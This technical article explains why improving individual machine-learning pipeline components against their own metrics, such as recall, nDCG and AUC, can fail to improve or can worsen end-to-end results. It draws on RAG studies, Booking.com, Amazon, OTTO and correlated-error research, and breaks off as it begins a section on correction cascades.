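# Optimising machine-learning pipeline components separately against their own metrics

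## What it means to optimise each component against its own metric

A machine-learning pipeline is a chain of components in which the output of one becomes the input of the next. Most machine-learning products have this form. A shop's search engine, for instance, has one model that gathers candidate products and another that ranks them. Different teams usually own different components, and each team improves its own against a component metric, a score for that component alone. The company wants to improve the end-to-end objective, the result the whole system exists to produce, such as correct answers, completed bookings or safe driving. Measuring that result for every small change is slow, so teams rely on the belief, often correct, that a better component makes a better system.

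A question-answering assistant is a convenient example because it has few parts and each has an obvious score. In *CAFE*, Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026) built one that searches about 500 Wikipedia paragraphs. A retriever turns the question and every paragraph into vectors and returns the paragraphs with vectors closest to the question's. A slower, more thorough reranker reorders the top 12 and keeps two. A language model then writes an answer using those two. This arrangement is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

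The retriever's team would track recall@k, the share of the relevant paragraphs that appear among the first k results. Each of the 50 test questions needed facts from two particular paragraphs. Recall was 0.76 for the first two results and 0.97 for the first 12, so a reranker that reordered those 12 could raise recall for the first two to at most 0.97. The reranker's team would track nDCG, a score for the order of a list. The language model's team might track faithfulness, which measures how well the passages support the claims in the answer. Users want a correct answer, which none of these metrics measures, so Lukassen and colleagues had a separate language model grade correctness from 0 to 2. The mean grade was 0.75 without retrieval, 1.48 with the retriever and 1.71 with the reranker added.

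### The basic metrics

Precision is the share of the returned items that are relevant. Recall is the share of the relevant items that the component returned. If two paragraphs hold the answer and one of them is among the first three results, precision@3 is 1/3 and recall@3 is 1/2. Neither number changes if the good paragraph moves from third place to first. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) does change, because each relevant item earns a credit that shrinks with its rank $i$:

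$$\text{nDCG@}k=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} rel_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible order}}$$

If the two relevant paragraphs are ranked first and fourth, the numerator of nDCG is 1 + 0.43. The best order ranks them first and second, so the denominator is 1 + 0.63 and nDCG is 1.43 / 1.63, or about 0.88.

Classifiers need other measures, and so do rerankers that output a probability. AUC (the area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Log loss punishes confident errors. A case with true label $y$ (1 or 0) and predicted probability $p$ costs

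$$-\,[\,y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\,]$$

so a prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it doesn't. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies: of the cases to which a model assigns 0.8, about 80% should turn out positive. These can come apart. Halve every probability that a well-calibrated model outputs and AUC stays exactly where it was, because the order is the same, while calibration is gone. That makes no difference to a later component that only sorts. A later component that multiplies the probability by a price, as an advertising auction does, will get every figure wrong.

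A component can also score higher on its own metrics without improving the pipeline's answers. *AuditKIT* (2026) compares two keyword-based retrievers in a toy demonstration with six questions and one small language model. One retriever scored higher on precision (0.50 against 0.39), recall (0.75 against 0.58) and nDCG (0.70 against 0.60), but the share of answers that matched the reference was 0.33 with both. Six questions are too few to establish which retriever is better.

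Recall@k sets a ceiling on the final result when answers must rest on the retrieved passages. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) argues for this ceiling because a model cannot read a passage it never receives. The ceiling does not hold for plain correctness, since a language model can answer some questions from what it learned in training. The largest model that Lukassen and colleagues tried averaged 1.13 out of 2 with no passages.

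### The assumption

Write the end-to-end objective as $J(c_1,\dots,c_n)$, where $c_i$ is the version of component $i$ now in use, and let $m_i$ be that component's metric. A team that replaces $c_i$ with $c_i'$ because the metric went up is assuming that

$$m_i(c_i')>m_i(c_i)\;\Rightarrow\; J(c_1,\dots,c_i',\dots,c_n)>J(c_1,\dots,c_i,\dots,c_n)$$

with every other component as it was.

Few teams state what they assume when they optimise each component separately. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) do so in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, to prove that a module-by-module search would find the best language model for each step of a system. They assume that overall performance rises with each module's performance, that the ranking of models for one module does not depend on which models fill the other modules, and that a better model in one module never lowers the performance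 of another. They add that these conditions do not always hold in practice.

A local score can look sensible and still fail to predict which component output will lead to a better result from the whole system. In *Optimas*, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) took pairs of outputs from the same component, ran the rest of the system on each, and recorded which led to the better final result. GPT-4o, given 20 examples and asked to judge the component outputs directly, agreed with the recorded outcome 49.5% of the time across five systems, which is about chance. A scoring model they trained on such outcomes agreed 78% of the time, but it needs regular retraining because updating one component changes how the other components' outputs affect the final result.

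When the assumption fails, the component's gain may have no effect on the pipeline. Chen and colleagues describe a two-step system in which one model finds an arithmetic problem in a table and a second model solves it. The problems contain a tricky comparison (is 10.9 greater than 10.11?). With GPT-4o mini in both steps, switching the first step to the much better Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained nothing, because the second step kept failing. With Claude in the first step and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the second, accuracy was 100%, while no model used for both steps had exceeded 30%. A team that judged the new first step only by its end-to-end effect would have rejected Claude, even though it was part of the combination that reached 100%.

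The change may also do harm, as in the worked example below. Or it may bring a real gain when tested that disappears when another component changes. Rerankers are the typical example, because a reranker helps by correcting the retriever's mistakes, and a better retriever makes fewer of them. *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?* (2026) reports that a reranker added only 0.013 to the ranking score with a strong retriever. In *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers* (2026), one current reranker added at most a point of nDCG@10, and it made the results of the two strongest retrievers worse. *Upgrade the Retriever First* (2026) reports the same pattern for a language model that enriches each passage before indexing. It added 8.7 points with BM25, a keyword-matching formula, but under one point with two vector-based retrievers.

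Engineers call this kind of dependence between components entanglement. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) measured how it affects combined improvements. Based on separate tests, the three largest retrieval improvements should together have raised nDCG@10 by 47%, but a pipeline with all three raised it by 17%. They suspect that the techniques partly do the same job. For faithfulness, the separate gains predicted a 28% rise and the best complete pipeline achieved 32%, so combining improvements does not always produce a shortfall.

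### A two-stage example

Suppose a retriever finds the best item for 80% of queries, and a ranker puts it first in 75% of those. The final stage can only choose from what the retriever returned, so the two rates multiply:

$$J = R \times S = 0.80\times 0.75 = 0.60$$

*ATTRICITE* (2026) uses the same identity for a system that recovers missing citations. The identity is exact as long as $S$ counts only the queries for which retrieval succeeded.

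Now a new retriever finds the best item for 90% of queries, a large improvement on its own metric. But a retriever that is better at finding the best item is usually also better at finding similar items, and with these closer alternatives present, the ranker picks the best item only 65% of the time. The pipeline's success rate is therefore 0.90 × 0.65 = 0.585, which is 1.5 percentage points lower than before. Out of 1,000 queries, the new retriever finds the best item for 100 that the old one missed. If the ranker's new rate applies evenly, it gets 65 of these right but fails on 80 of the 600 that it used to get right.

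The break-even rate follows directly. The new system matches the old one when $0.90\times S' = 0.60$, so $S'$ must be at least 66.7%. In general,

$$S' \ge \frac{R\,S}{R'}$$

and the retriever's team cannot tell from recall alone which side of the line the ranker will land on.

The numbers are invented, but real ones are similar. In *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank*, Sorathiya, Zhang and Akhbari (2026) describe a system at Amazon that picks the right software agent for a request. A retriever proposes 15 candidates and a language model ranks them. They tried three retrievers on a registry of 5,885 agents. In the table below, the last column is the middle column divided by the first.

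| Retriever | Right agent among the 15 | Right agent ranked first | Implied ranker rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 56.9% | 41.8% | 73.5% |
| ToolBench-IR | 59.6% | 38.1% | 63.9% |
| BGE | 62.6% | 41.2% | 65.8% |

BGE and ToolBench-IR both beat BM25 on the retriever's metric, but neither beat it on the outcome. With BGE, the ranker rate had to be 66.8% to match BM25's outcome, but it was 65.8%, which left the outcome 0.6 points lower. That drop is well within the uncertainty of 1.5 to 3 points that Sorathiya and colleagues give for this benchmark, so it is fairer to treat it as no effect. ToolBench-IR's drop of 3.7 points is harder to attribute to chance.

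The paper's explanation is that the gain did not carry through because the ranker's accuracy is flat across retrievers. This can't be right, because a ranker with flat accuracy would have passed the gain on in full. For the gain to vanish, the ranker must have done worse on the new candidates, as the division shows.

### The case for working this way

Separate optimisation is still reasonable, because the cost of testing every combination of components grows very quickly. Levy and colleagues studied eight stages with two to five options each, which makes 30,720 possible pipelines. They estimated that running them all would cost about $600,000 in language-model fees, and ran 167. Measuring a retriever's recall, by contrast, takes a few minutes and a file of stored queries with labelled passages. It needs no language model and no users, whereas an A/B test (a randomised comparison on live users)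 needs a lot of time and traffic.

Separate metrics also give each team a metric it can improve on its own. The retrieval team doesn't have to wait for the language-model team to finish, or argue about whose change caused a drop in performance. Specialists can work in parallel on problems they understand.

Then there is fault-finding. When the final answer is wrong, the end-to-end score reveals nothing about where it went wrong. *ATTRICITE* separates retrieval failures, in which the target never appeared among the candidates, from selection failures, in which it appeared and the model chose something else. *ragR* (2026), a software package for building and assessing such assistants, reports two scores for the retrieved passages and two for the answer for the same reason. In *AuditKIT*'s small test, moving the question from after the passages to before them changed the answers while the retrieval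 scores stood still, so nobody would have gone looking in the retriever. Sorathiya and colleagues could say that about 70% of their system's misses on large registries happened at retrieval. (Knowing this did not hand them a fix, as the table shows.)

The assumption very often holds. Chen and colleagues found that overall performance rises with module performance in many cases, which is why their search works. Sorathiya and colleagues reduced 1,000 tool descriptions to bare names, then had a language model write fuller profiles from those names. The retriever's recall over its first 15 results rose from 0.13 to 0.47, and the share of requests with the right tool in first place rose from 8.5% to 34.1%. When a component is bad enough to hold the system back, improving it by almost any reasonable metric will help, but problems start once the easy gains are gone.

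### Why software modularity carries over badly

Programmers have successfully split large systems into modules for decades, but *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) argues that this practice depends on having a specification that determines whether a given output is correct, and that learned components have no such specification.

They compare machine-learning pipelines with tax software, in which one module computes adjusted gross income, another computes deductions, and a third writes the return. For any input, each module's output is either right or wrong. If the return is wrong, a programmer can check each module's output against the input it received to find the faulty one. A correct fix to one module should never make the whole program less correct, though at worst it may expose an existing bug in another module.

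As a counterexample, Kästner and colleagues describe an image-captioning system that Besmira Nushi and colleagues analysed in 2017. A detector lists the objects in a picture with confidence scores, a language model composes 500 sentences from those words, and a ranker picks the sentence that best fits the picture. The system captioned one photograph "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", though it contained no computer. Nushi's team corrected the detector's list by hand, deleting "computer" and giving full confidence to everything that was in the picture. The new caption described a person in glasses holding the teddy bear, although there was no person on the corrected list. Kästner and colleagues guess that the extra weight on "glasses" favoured sentences with glasses in them, and that the language model rated a person in glasses as more plausible than a bear in glasses.

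It is hard to say which component should be fixed. The detector's output was now perfect, and the language model had produced a plausible caption, as it was meant to. In another case, the caption put a blender on top of a cake. The detector had reported a non-existent blender with low confidence, the language model had generated an odd sentence that included it, and the ranker had selected that sentence even though the language model ranked it 108th out of 500. Every component contributed to the mistake, but there was no rule against what any of them did, because people use machine learning precisely when nobody can write the rules down.

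A team instead has a test set and an average score, and averages don't combine the way correctness does. If two modules are right on every input, so is the system built from them. But when two models are each right 90% of the time and the result needs both, the system is right anywhere from 80% to 90% of the time, depending on whether their errors fall on the same cases. Even that range assumes that the second model stays 90% accurate on whatever the first one passes to it, an assumption that failed in the two-stage example.

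Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that most specifications for ordinary software are informal or missing, and that separately tested features often conflict. For example, one blog plugin inserts weather reports and another turns punctuation into smileys, and together they mangle the text that both match. Engineers still divide large systems into components because nobody can understand a whole one at once, and this mostly works. With learned models, the division is more of a choice. Some entrants in the captioning competition trained a single model to go from picture to sentence. Those who kept separate components could build in their own idea of how the task breaks down, and could train the language model on far more captions than there were captioned pictures.

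## Checking whether a component metric predicts the final outcome

A company that has run A/B tests for some years can use its records to check whether a component metric predicts the end-to-end objective. For each version of the component it tested on users, it can compare the change in the component metric offline (on stored data) with the change in the end-to-end objective in the A/B test. If the metric is a good predictor, the versions that improved it most offline will usually have improved the end-to-end objective most too.

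### Comparing past launches

The component metric and the final outcome should both be measured as differences from the control in the same test. Absolute levels are misleading because almost everything in a growing product rises over time. For example, *Applying deep learning to Airbnb search* (2019), a blog summary of the search team's paper on moving to neural networks, describes charts in which nDCG and bookings both improve over a series of deployed models. The two curves would look alike even if the size of each nDCG gain were unrelated to the size of the booking gain that followed.

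The list should also include failures, because the launches that would count against the metric are among them. Airbnb's team wrote that its unsuccessful attempts outnumbered the successful ones, and the first neural network it put into production did not change bookings.

The table below shows eight invented tests of a search ranker, sorted by the offline change.

| Test | Change in nDCG | Change in bookings |
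|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6% | −0.3% |
| B | −0.2% | +0.1% |
| C | +0.3% | −0.1% |
| D | +0.5% | +0.4% |
| E | +0.9% | +0.2% |
| F | +1.2% | −0.2% |
| G | +1.6% | +0.5% |
| H | +2.1% | +0.3% |

The simplest measure is sign agreement, the share of tests in which nDCG and bookings moved in the same direction. Here it is 5 out of 8, or 63%. Always predicting a rise in bookings would also have scored 63%, because bookings rose in five of the eight tests. If a team only tests versions that improved nDCG offline, sign agreement always equals the share of tests in which bookings rose, so it can't be used to judge the metric.

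Rank correlation uses more of the information. Rank the tests by offline change, rank them again by online change, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of test $i$. Spearman's coefficient for $n$ tests is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 34}{8\times 63}\approx 0.60$$

A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Pearson correlation instead measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so a single huge launch can dominate it.

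A correlation of 0.6 looks respectable, but eight tests are very few. A common approximation for the 95% confidence interval converts the correlation $r$ to a new scale, adds and subtracts a margin, and converts both ends back:

$$z=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad z\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For the table, this gives an interval from about −0.2 to 0.9, which is consistent with both a useless metric and an excellent one. With 50 tests and the same correlation, the interval would be about 0.4 to 0.75.

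### Booking.com's 23 comparisons

Researchers have long reported mismatches between offline and online results. In *Predictive Model Performance*, Yi, Chen and colleagues described substantial discrepancies in advertising on Microsoft's search engine Bing. *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce* (2018) cites a news site where offline and online evaluations differed greatly, and a film-recommendation study that found moderate correlations between the two but also several failed predictions.

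The best-known figures come from the travel site Booking.com. In 2019 Lucas Bernardi, Themis Mavridis and Pablo Estevez published lessons from about 150 of its models. For 23 classifiers and rankers, they compared a new model with the one already in use. Offline, they measured classifiers by AUC and rankers by mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct item). Online, they used a business metric such as conversion, the share of visitors who book. According to *Surprise*, a Data Science Central article about the paper, most of the new models improved offline. But the Pearson correlation between offline and online change was −0.1.

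With 23 comparisons, the formula above gives a 90% interval from about −0.44 to 0.26. So a strong positive correlation among these launches is unlikely, but a weak correlation in either direction is quite possible.

Bernardi and colleagues offer four explanations. One is value saturation, where a product may already have gained nearly all the value that better predictions can bring. Another is segment saturation, which is a problem with the test itself. As models improve, the new one agrees with the old one for more users, and only the remaining users can show any difference. Motohashi (2019) gives an example in *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a set of slides on the paper. If the old model is right 80% of the time, and the new one fixes half of its errors but makes new errors in 5% of cases, the two models differ in only about 15% of cases.

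In the other two explanations, improving the model can make the outcome worse. The first is that a model can over-optimise a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one on screen. People clicked on them, presumably to compare, and then had so many near-identical options that fewer booked. The second is an "uncanny valley" effect, in which very accurate predictions unsettle people. Saturation would flatten the relationship between offline and online gains, whereas these two effects would make it negative at high accuracy. The 23 comparisons are too few to distinguish a flat relationship from a slightly negative one.

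Whether a component metric predicts the final outcome also depends on how the product uses the model. *Learning to Match* (2018), also about a travel website, points out that some models only choose a colour while others decide which destinations people see. For many uses, a good-enough model delivers nearly all the value, and only a very large gain in accuracy has a visible commercial effect. A component's position in the pipeline can matter too. In the advertising system described in *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024), offline metrics correlated better with revenue at the pre-ranking stage than at the earlier matching stage. The paper suggests that where several pathways run in parallel, a model's offline score predicts revenue well only if its pathway largely determines the result.

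Speed is another possible cause. *150 successful machine learning models*, a blog post on the same paper, reports that Booking.com slowed its pages on purpose and found that about 30% more delay reduced conversions by about 0.5%. AUC doesn't measure delay, so a more accurate but slower model can have a higher AUC offline and still reduce bookings.

The −0.1 correlation may also be misleading because it pools very different components. Some of the models predicted travellers' preferences, others chose text or adjusted the interface, and others estimated how likely someone was to book. A 1% rise in AUC might matter a lot for one of these and not at all for another, so pooling them could hide a good correlation within each group. A team should therefore calculate a separate correlation for each component and metric, although this leaves fewer launches for each calculation.

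### Metrics that did predict the outcome

Amazon's results are very different. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared 114 pairs of ranking models in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* They measured the online difference by interleaving, which merges two models' results into one list and compares how well each model's products do with the same user. Interleaving is far more sensitive than an A/B test, and 101 of the 114 pairs differed significantly in units purchased. Offline, they replayed about two million real queries and scored the models with 36 metrics.

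When purchased products were counted as relevant, nDCG@10 was higher for the better-selling model in 94% of all pairs (95% interval 88% to 97%), and in 97% of the pairs that differed significantly. The interval is probably a little too narrow because it assumes the pairs are independent. The 114 pairs involve only 113 models, so many models appear in more than one pair.

The choice of label mattered far more than the choice of formula. When Wang and colleagues instead labelled each product with its estimated probability of purchase for that query, corrected for the position in which it appeared, agreement for nDCG fell to between 71% and 75% of all pairs. These versions of nDCG distinguished models at least as reliably, with statistically significant differences for up to 99.4% of model pairs, against 99.0% for the purchase labels. A metric can therefore separate models reliably and still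 score the worse one higher. The purchase labels had an advantage because they measured almost the same thing as the online outcome, which was the number of units purchased. A team whose offline labels are clicks or human judgements shouldn't expect agreement as high as 94%.

The answer also depends on which outcome the team chooses. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) tested a recommender that predicted both clicks and orders at the German online shop OTTO. The model took the relative weight of the two tasks as an input, so they could serve several versions from a single model. For two weeks in 2024, they used a different weight for each of five user groups, with about 26.5 million impressions in total.

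A 1% increase in recall@20 was associated with 0.9% more clicks per impression but 0.2% fewer orders per click. The extra clicks outweighed this loss, so the shop sold more units overall. Judged only by orders per click, higher recall would have looked harmful. To predict units sold, Wilm and Normann multiplied recall@20 by a new metric, order density. This is the share of items that users ordered, out of those that they clicked and the model had ranked in its top 20.

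The OTTO result has tight confidence intervals because it uses millions of impressions. But it covers only five values of recall, all from one model that traded clicks against orders. A different model might improve recall without losing any orders, and we can't predict from this experiment what would happen then.

Google Discover, a feed of articles, videos and posts, is another favourable case. Its ranking model tended to place videos too low compared with web articles. Ordinary AUC largely hid this because it mostly compares items of the same type. In *Heterogeneous Ranking in Industrial-Scale Recommender Systems*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a score that weights overall AUC at 0.8 and the average AUC for comparisons between content types at 0.2. A new model raised this score from 0.679 to 0.691 for positive reactions such as clicks and likes, and from 0.939 to 0.949 for negative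 ones such as dismissals.

In subsequent A/B tests on 1% of traffic, daily users rose by 0.22% (±0.11) and viewed impressions by 0.48% (±0.34), and people engaged with a wider variety of content. The online gains closely align with the offline ones, as Bai and colleagues write, but this is one new architecture against one baseline, which would be a single row in the table of launches. The result is better evidence for designing metrics by finding a known fault in the product and building a score that detects it.

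### Large differences and small ones

Simulation lets researchers compare good and bad recommenders without giving real users bad recommendations. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) ran eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. They tuned each recommender on stored ratings and measured its nDCG and its root mean squared error, a measure of how far its predicted ratings were from the true ones. Simulated users then rated the recommendations they received, and the recommenders retrained on the new ratings as they came in. Both offline metrics predicted the average rating in all six environments.

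The eleven recommenders included one that guessed at random and one that could see the true ratings, a wider range of quality than any company has in its launch history. Among the better recommenders, further gains in nDCG brought smaller and smaller gains in ratings, and a mature product probably already has a recommender of that quality.

Some recommenders also did much better than their offline scores suggested. A neural network called AutoRec was barely better than random guessing at first, but it caught up with the best recommenders once it could learn from ratings of its own recommendations. Krauth and colleagues avoided a common difficulty by drawing the stored ratings at random, whereas a real company's stored data mostly cover items that an earlier model recommended. They warn that a metric's success in simulation doesn't establish that it will work with real users.

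A 2024 test on the website of the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet shows how large and small gaps differ with real readers. In *ZoRRO*, Kruse, Tofteskov and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of recommending articles. The ZoRRO method is a simple formula that favours recent articles similar to those the reader has read. NRMS is a neural network, and the third method lists the most popular articles.

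| Method | Offline AUC | Online click-through |
|---|---|---|
| ZoRRO | 63.8% | 4.19% |
| NRMS | 62.5% | 4.33% |
| Most popular | 59.7% | 2.96% |

AUC correctly ranked the popularity list last but reversed the top two. ZoRRO and NRMS each had nearly 1.6 million impressions, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Kruse and colleagues suggest that the offline and live settings differed too much, a form of training-serving skew. The offline data came mainly from the front page, while the live recommendations appeared further down the page and drew on a changing list of articles. ZoRRO's tendency to recommend fresh news may have suited the front page better. Its top five articles typically spanned about 10 hours, against nearly 21 hours for NRMS. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately. ZoRRO is also more than 600 times faster, so a publisher might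 reasonably choose it anyway.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) pairs offline scores with A/B results in 18 ways for an assistant that suggests code edits. The candidate models came from two phases of development. Some of the correlations were weak, and some changed sign between the phases. For one offline score, one phase had a single candidate and the other had nine with nearly the same score, so according to the paper, the data do not establish that score as a predictor. With 18 pairings, at least one will often appear strongly correlated by chance, so a team that chooses a metric this way should check it against later launches.

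### Why a weak correlation can mislead

Most teams A/B test only the versions that did well offline. This makes sense for choosing launches, but it removes the bad versions that would have shown what the metric is good for. Suppose the correlation across all candidates is $r$, and the offline scores of the tested ones have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) that is only a fraction $k$ of the original. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation among the tested versions is

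$$r_{\text{tested}}=\frac{rk}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2k^2}}$$

If scores follow a bell curve, testing only the best quarter cuts their spread to about half. A correlation of 0.6 between the metric and the final outcome then falls to 0.35, although the metric is as good as before. Statisticians call this range restriction. Motohashi's slides show that Booking.com compared each new model with one that had already proved its value in an earlier trial, so range restriction probably affects its record.

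One way to check whether a component metric predicts the final outcome is to test a deliberately worse version of the component. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) lists 28 checks for machine-learning systems in production, including one that offline metrics correlate with the real impact on users. Breck, Cai and colleagues suggest measuring this relationship in small A/B tests with an intentionally degraded model. To get versions of different quality from a model with only one task, Wilm and Normann propose adding a second training goal that pushes the predictions towards equal probabilities for all items, then varying that goal's weight.

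Testing with a degraded model also has a limitation. If returns diminish, as they did in the simulations, making the metric worse can harm the final outcome a lot even though improving it further would help very little. The experiment can therefore show that the metric's current level is worth protecting, but not that improving it further would be worthwhile.

Noise in the A/B tests weakens the correlation further. The reliability of the online results is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between versions, and the rest is chance. If the offline scores are precise, the measured correlation is

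$$r_{\text{measured}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

so a true correlation of 0.6 with a reliability of 0.5 appears as about 0.42. This effect is called attenuation.

A team can estimate the reliability from the standard errors of its A/B tests. The booking changes in the table of eight tests have a variance of 0.084. If each test had a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, chance would account for 0.2², or 0.04, of that variance, and the reliability would be about 0.52.

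Bookings are a particularly noisy outcome. At Airbnb, a booking usually costs at least several hundred dollars and comes at the end of a long search. *Continuous Attribution of Episodical Outcomes for More Efficient and Targeted Online Measurement* (2022) points out that a longer search leaves more room for outside events to affect the result. Page views and clicks are less noisy, but they are different outcomes. At OTTO, clicks per impression and orders per click moved in opposite directions. Interleaving reduces the noise without changing the outcome, which is probably one reason Amazon's agreement was so high.

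Together, these effects could explain a good part of Booking.com's result. If the true correlation across all candidates were 0.6, testing only the best quarter would reduce it to 0.35, and a reliability of 0.5 would then reduce it to about 0.24, just inside the interval of −0.44 to 0.26. But this assumes strong selection and a lot of noise, and neither figure is known for Booking.com. A metric with no relationship to the outcome would fit the data better.

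Both corrections can only make a correlation larger, so a team that likes its metric has reason to use them carefully. They also widen the confidence interval. For the eight invented tests, dividing by the square root of 0.52 raises the correlation from 0.60 to about 0.83 but moves the lower end of the interval from about −0.2 to nearly −0.3.

### What a team may conclude

If the correlation is strong and the whole interval is well above zero, a team can use the metric to decide which candidates to A/B test. *Offline Ranking Validation* (Schütt and Lutz, 2022) describes this practice in OTTO's search team. Offline scores reduce a large field of rankings to a manageable number, but they don't replace the A/B test. The metric is more trustworthy for large differences than for small ones, and for the kinds of change used to calculate the correlation. A team should recalculate the correlation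 after a major redesign, since some of Copilot's correlations changed sign from one phase of development to the next.

If the correlation is still near zero after allowing for noise, and the interval is narrow, the team should stop using the metric to choose between good candidates. It should try new labels before a new formula, because a change of label at Amazon moved agreement by about 20 percentage points. The team can keep the old metric as a check for broken models, since near-zero correlation among good models doesn't justify launching one whose score has collapsed. Booking.com took much the same position, calling offline performance "just a health check" in a section heading of its paper.

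Many teams will find their interval too wide to decide anything. With 23 launches, even a measured correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.7, which doesn't justify either dropping the metric or launching a change based on it alone. The team should keep running A/B tests for changes that matter and add each result to the list, including the failures. It will usually learn more from a small test with a degraded model, or with a few candidates that the offline gate would normally reject, than from several further launches with nearly identical scores.

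## Why a better component can make the whole system worse

Even a component metric that has been reliable in the past can rise in a release that makes the whole system worse. The usual suspected cause is entanglement, the dependence between components that made a reranker's gain shrink once the retriever improved. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) describes entanglement based on experience at Google, starting with how it occurs within a single model.

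### Changing Anything Changes Everything

Suppose a model uses input signals $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Training sets each signal's weight based on all the others, so if the values of $x_1$ shift, the best weights for the other $n-1$ signals may shift too. Adding or removing a signal can have the same effect. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and apply it to training settings, sampling methods and the choice of data as well as to inputs. In a pipeline, $x_1$ is often the output of another team's model, so improving that model changes the inputs of every model that uses its output.

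For example, if two distance sensors make independent errors, each with a variance of 4, the best combined estimate weights them equally and has a variance of 2. If an upgrade then cuts the first sensor's variance to 1, the combined variance falls to 1.25 with the old weights and to 0.8 with the new best weights, which are 0.8 and 0.2. The second sensor's best weight drops from 0.5 to 0.2 even though that sensor has not changed.

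In this example the upgrade helped even before anyone adjusted the weights. CACE implies that a change can affect the rest of the system, but not that it will do harm, and Sculley and colleagues give no figures for how often harm occurs. They do describe arrangements in which a better component makes the final result worse, such as a group of models whose errors become too alike, or a model that exists to correct another model.

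### Errors that overlap

Three classifiers answer the same yes-or-no question, and the majority decides. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3+3\times 0.8^2\times 0.2=0.512+0.384=0.896$$

Now the team that owns classifier A replaces it with a model that is right 85% of the time. Every error the new model makes falls on a case that classifier B also gets wrong, while C's errors remain independent of both. In 1,000 cases, A and B are both wrong in 150, and the vote fails in all of those whatever C answers. In another 50, B is wrong and A is right, and the vote fails in the 10 where C is also wrong. The vote therefore fails in 160 cases, up from 104 before the upgrade, and is right only 84% of the time.

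The loss comes entirely from the overlap. If the new model's errors had been independent of B's, the vote would have risen to 91.2%. For cases in between, let $q$ be the share of all cases that the new A and B both get wrong. To find the vote's error rate, add the chance that each pair is wrong and subtract twice the chance that all three are, because the sum counts those cases three times:

$$q+(0.15\times 0.2)+(0.2\times 0.2)-2\times 0.2q=0.07+0.6q$$

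This equals the old error rate of 10.4% when $q$ is about 5.7%, or 38% of the new model's errors. Independent errors would overlap 20% of the time, so the upgrade still helps if the overlap is somewhat higher than that, but not if it exceeds 38%. If all of the new A's errors overlap, it has to be right 92% of the time to match the old vote.

Language models overlap a lot. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, did so 99.9% of the time, although nobody has publicly stated a connection between the two. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed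 for models from the same company. So replacing a weak model with a strong one may well bring its errors closer to those of the other strong models in the system. (This measure counts identical wrong answers, which matters in a vote among several options. It doesn't count how often two models fail on the same question, which is what $q$ measures.)

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote of fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models' average accuracy was about 75%. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time, but the actual vote scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. The paper attributes this to correlated errors, since the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Giving the weakest models, which scored about 58%, the same vote as the strongest probably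 hurt too. Some of the shared errors came from missing information, as two of the ten hardest questions concerned an official resolution whose text none of the models received. Pipeline components that read the same incomplete input will likewise make the same errors.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that if models' errors are independent, the best group of a given size for yes-or-no questions consists of the most accurate models. On real medical questions, choosing by individual accuracy picked four OpenAI models in a row, and the group was wrong 17.0% of the time, about as often as the best single model (16.9% in one run). A method that also measured what each model added to those already in the group reached an error rate of 16.3% with five models from four companies. That gain is small, and diversity alone would not have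 produced it. A method that focused on avoiding redundancy added much weaker models, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

Turkmen and colleagues also derive a floor for the error rate that no number of models can get below. In their statistical model, each language model has a hidden score for each question and errs when the score is low. If every model has accuracy $\alpha$ and any two models' scores have correlation $\rho$, the floor is

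$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The medical models had an average $\rho$ of 0.55. With that correlation and an accuracy of 80%, the floor is 12.8%, so an unlimited supply of such models would do worse than the three independent classifiers, which fail 10.4% of the time.

### Correction cascades

A correction cascade usually starts as a shortcut. A team has a model for one problem and needs one for a slightly different problem, so it trains a second model that takes the first model's output and learns a small correction. Other teams may later stack more corrections on that.

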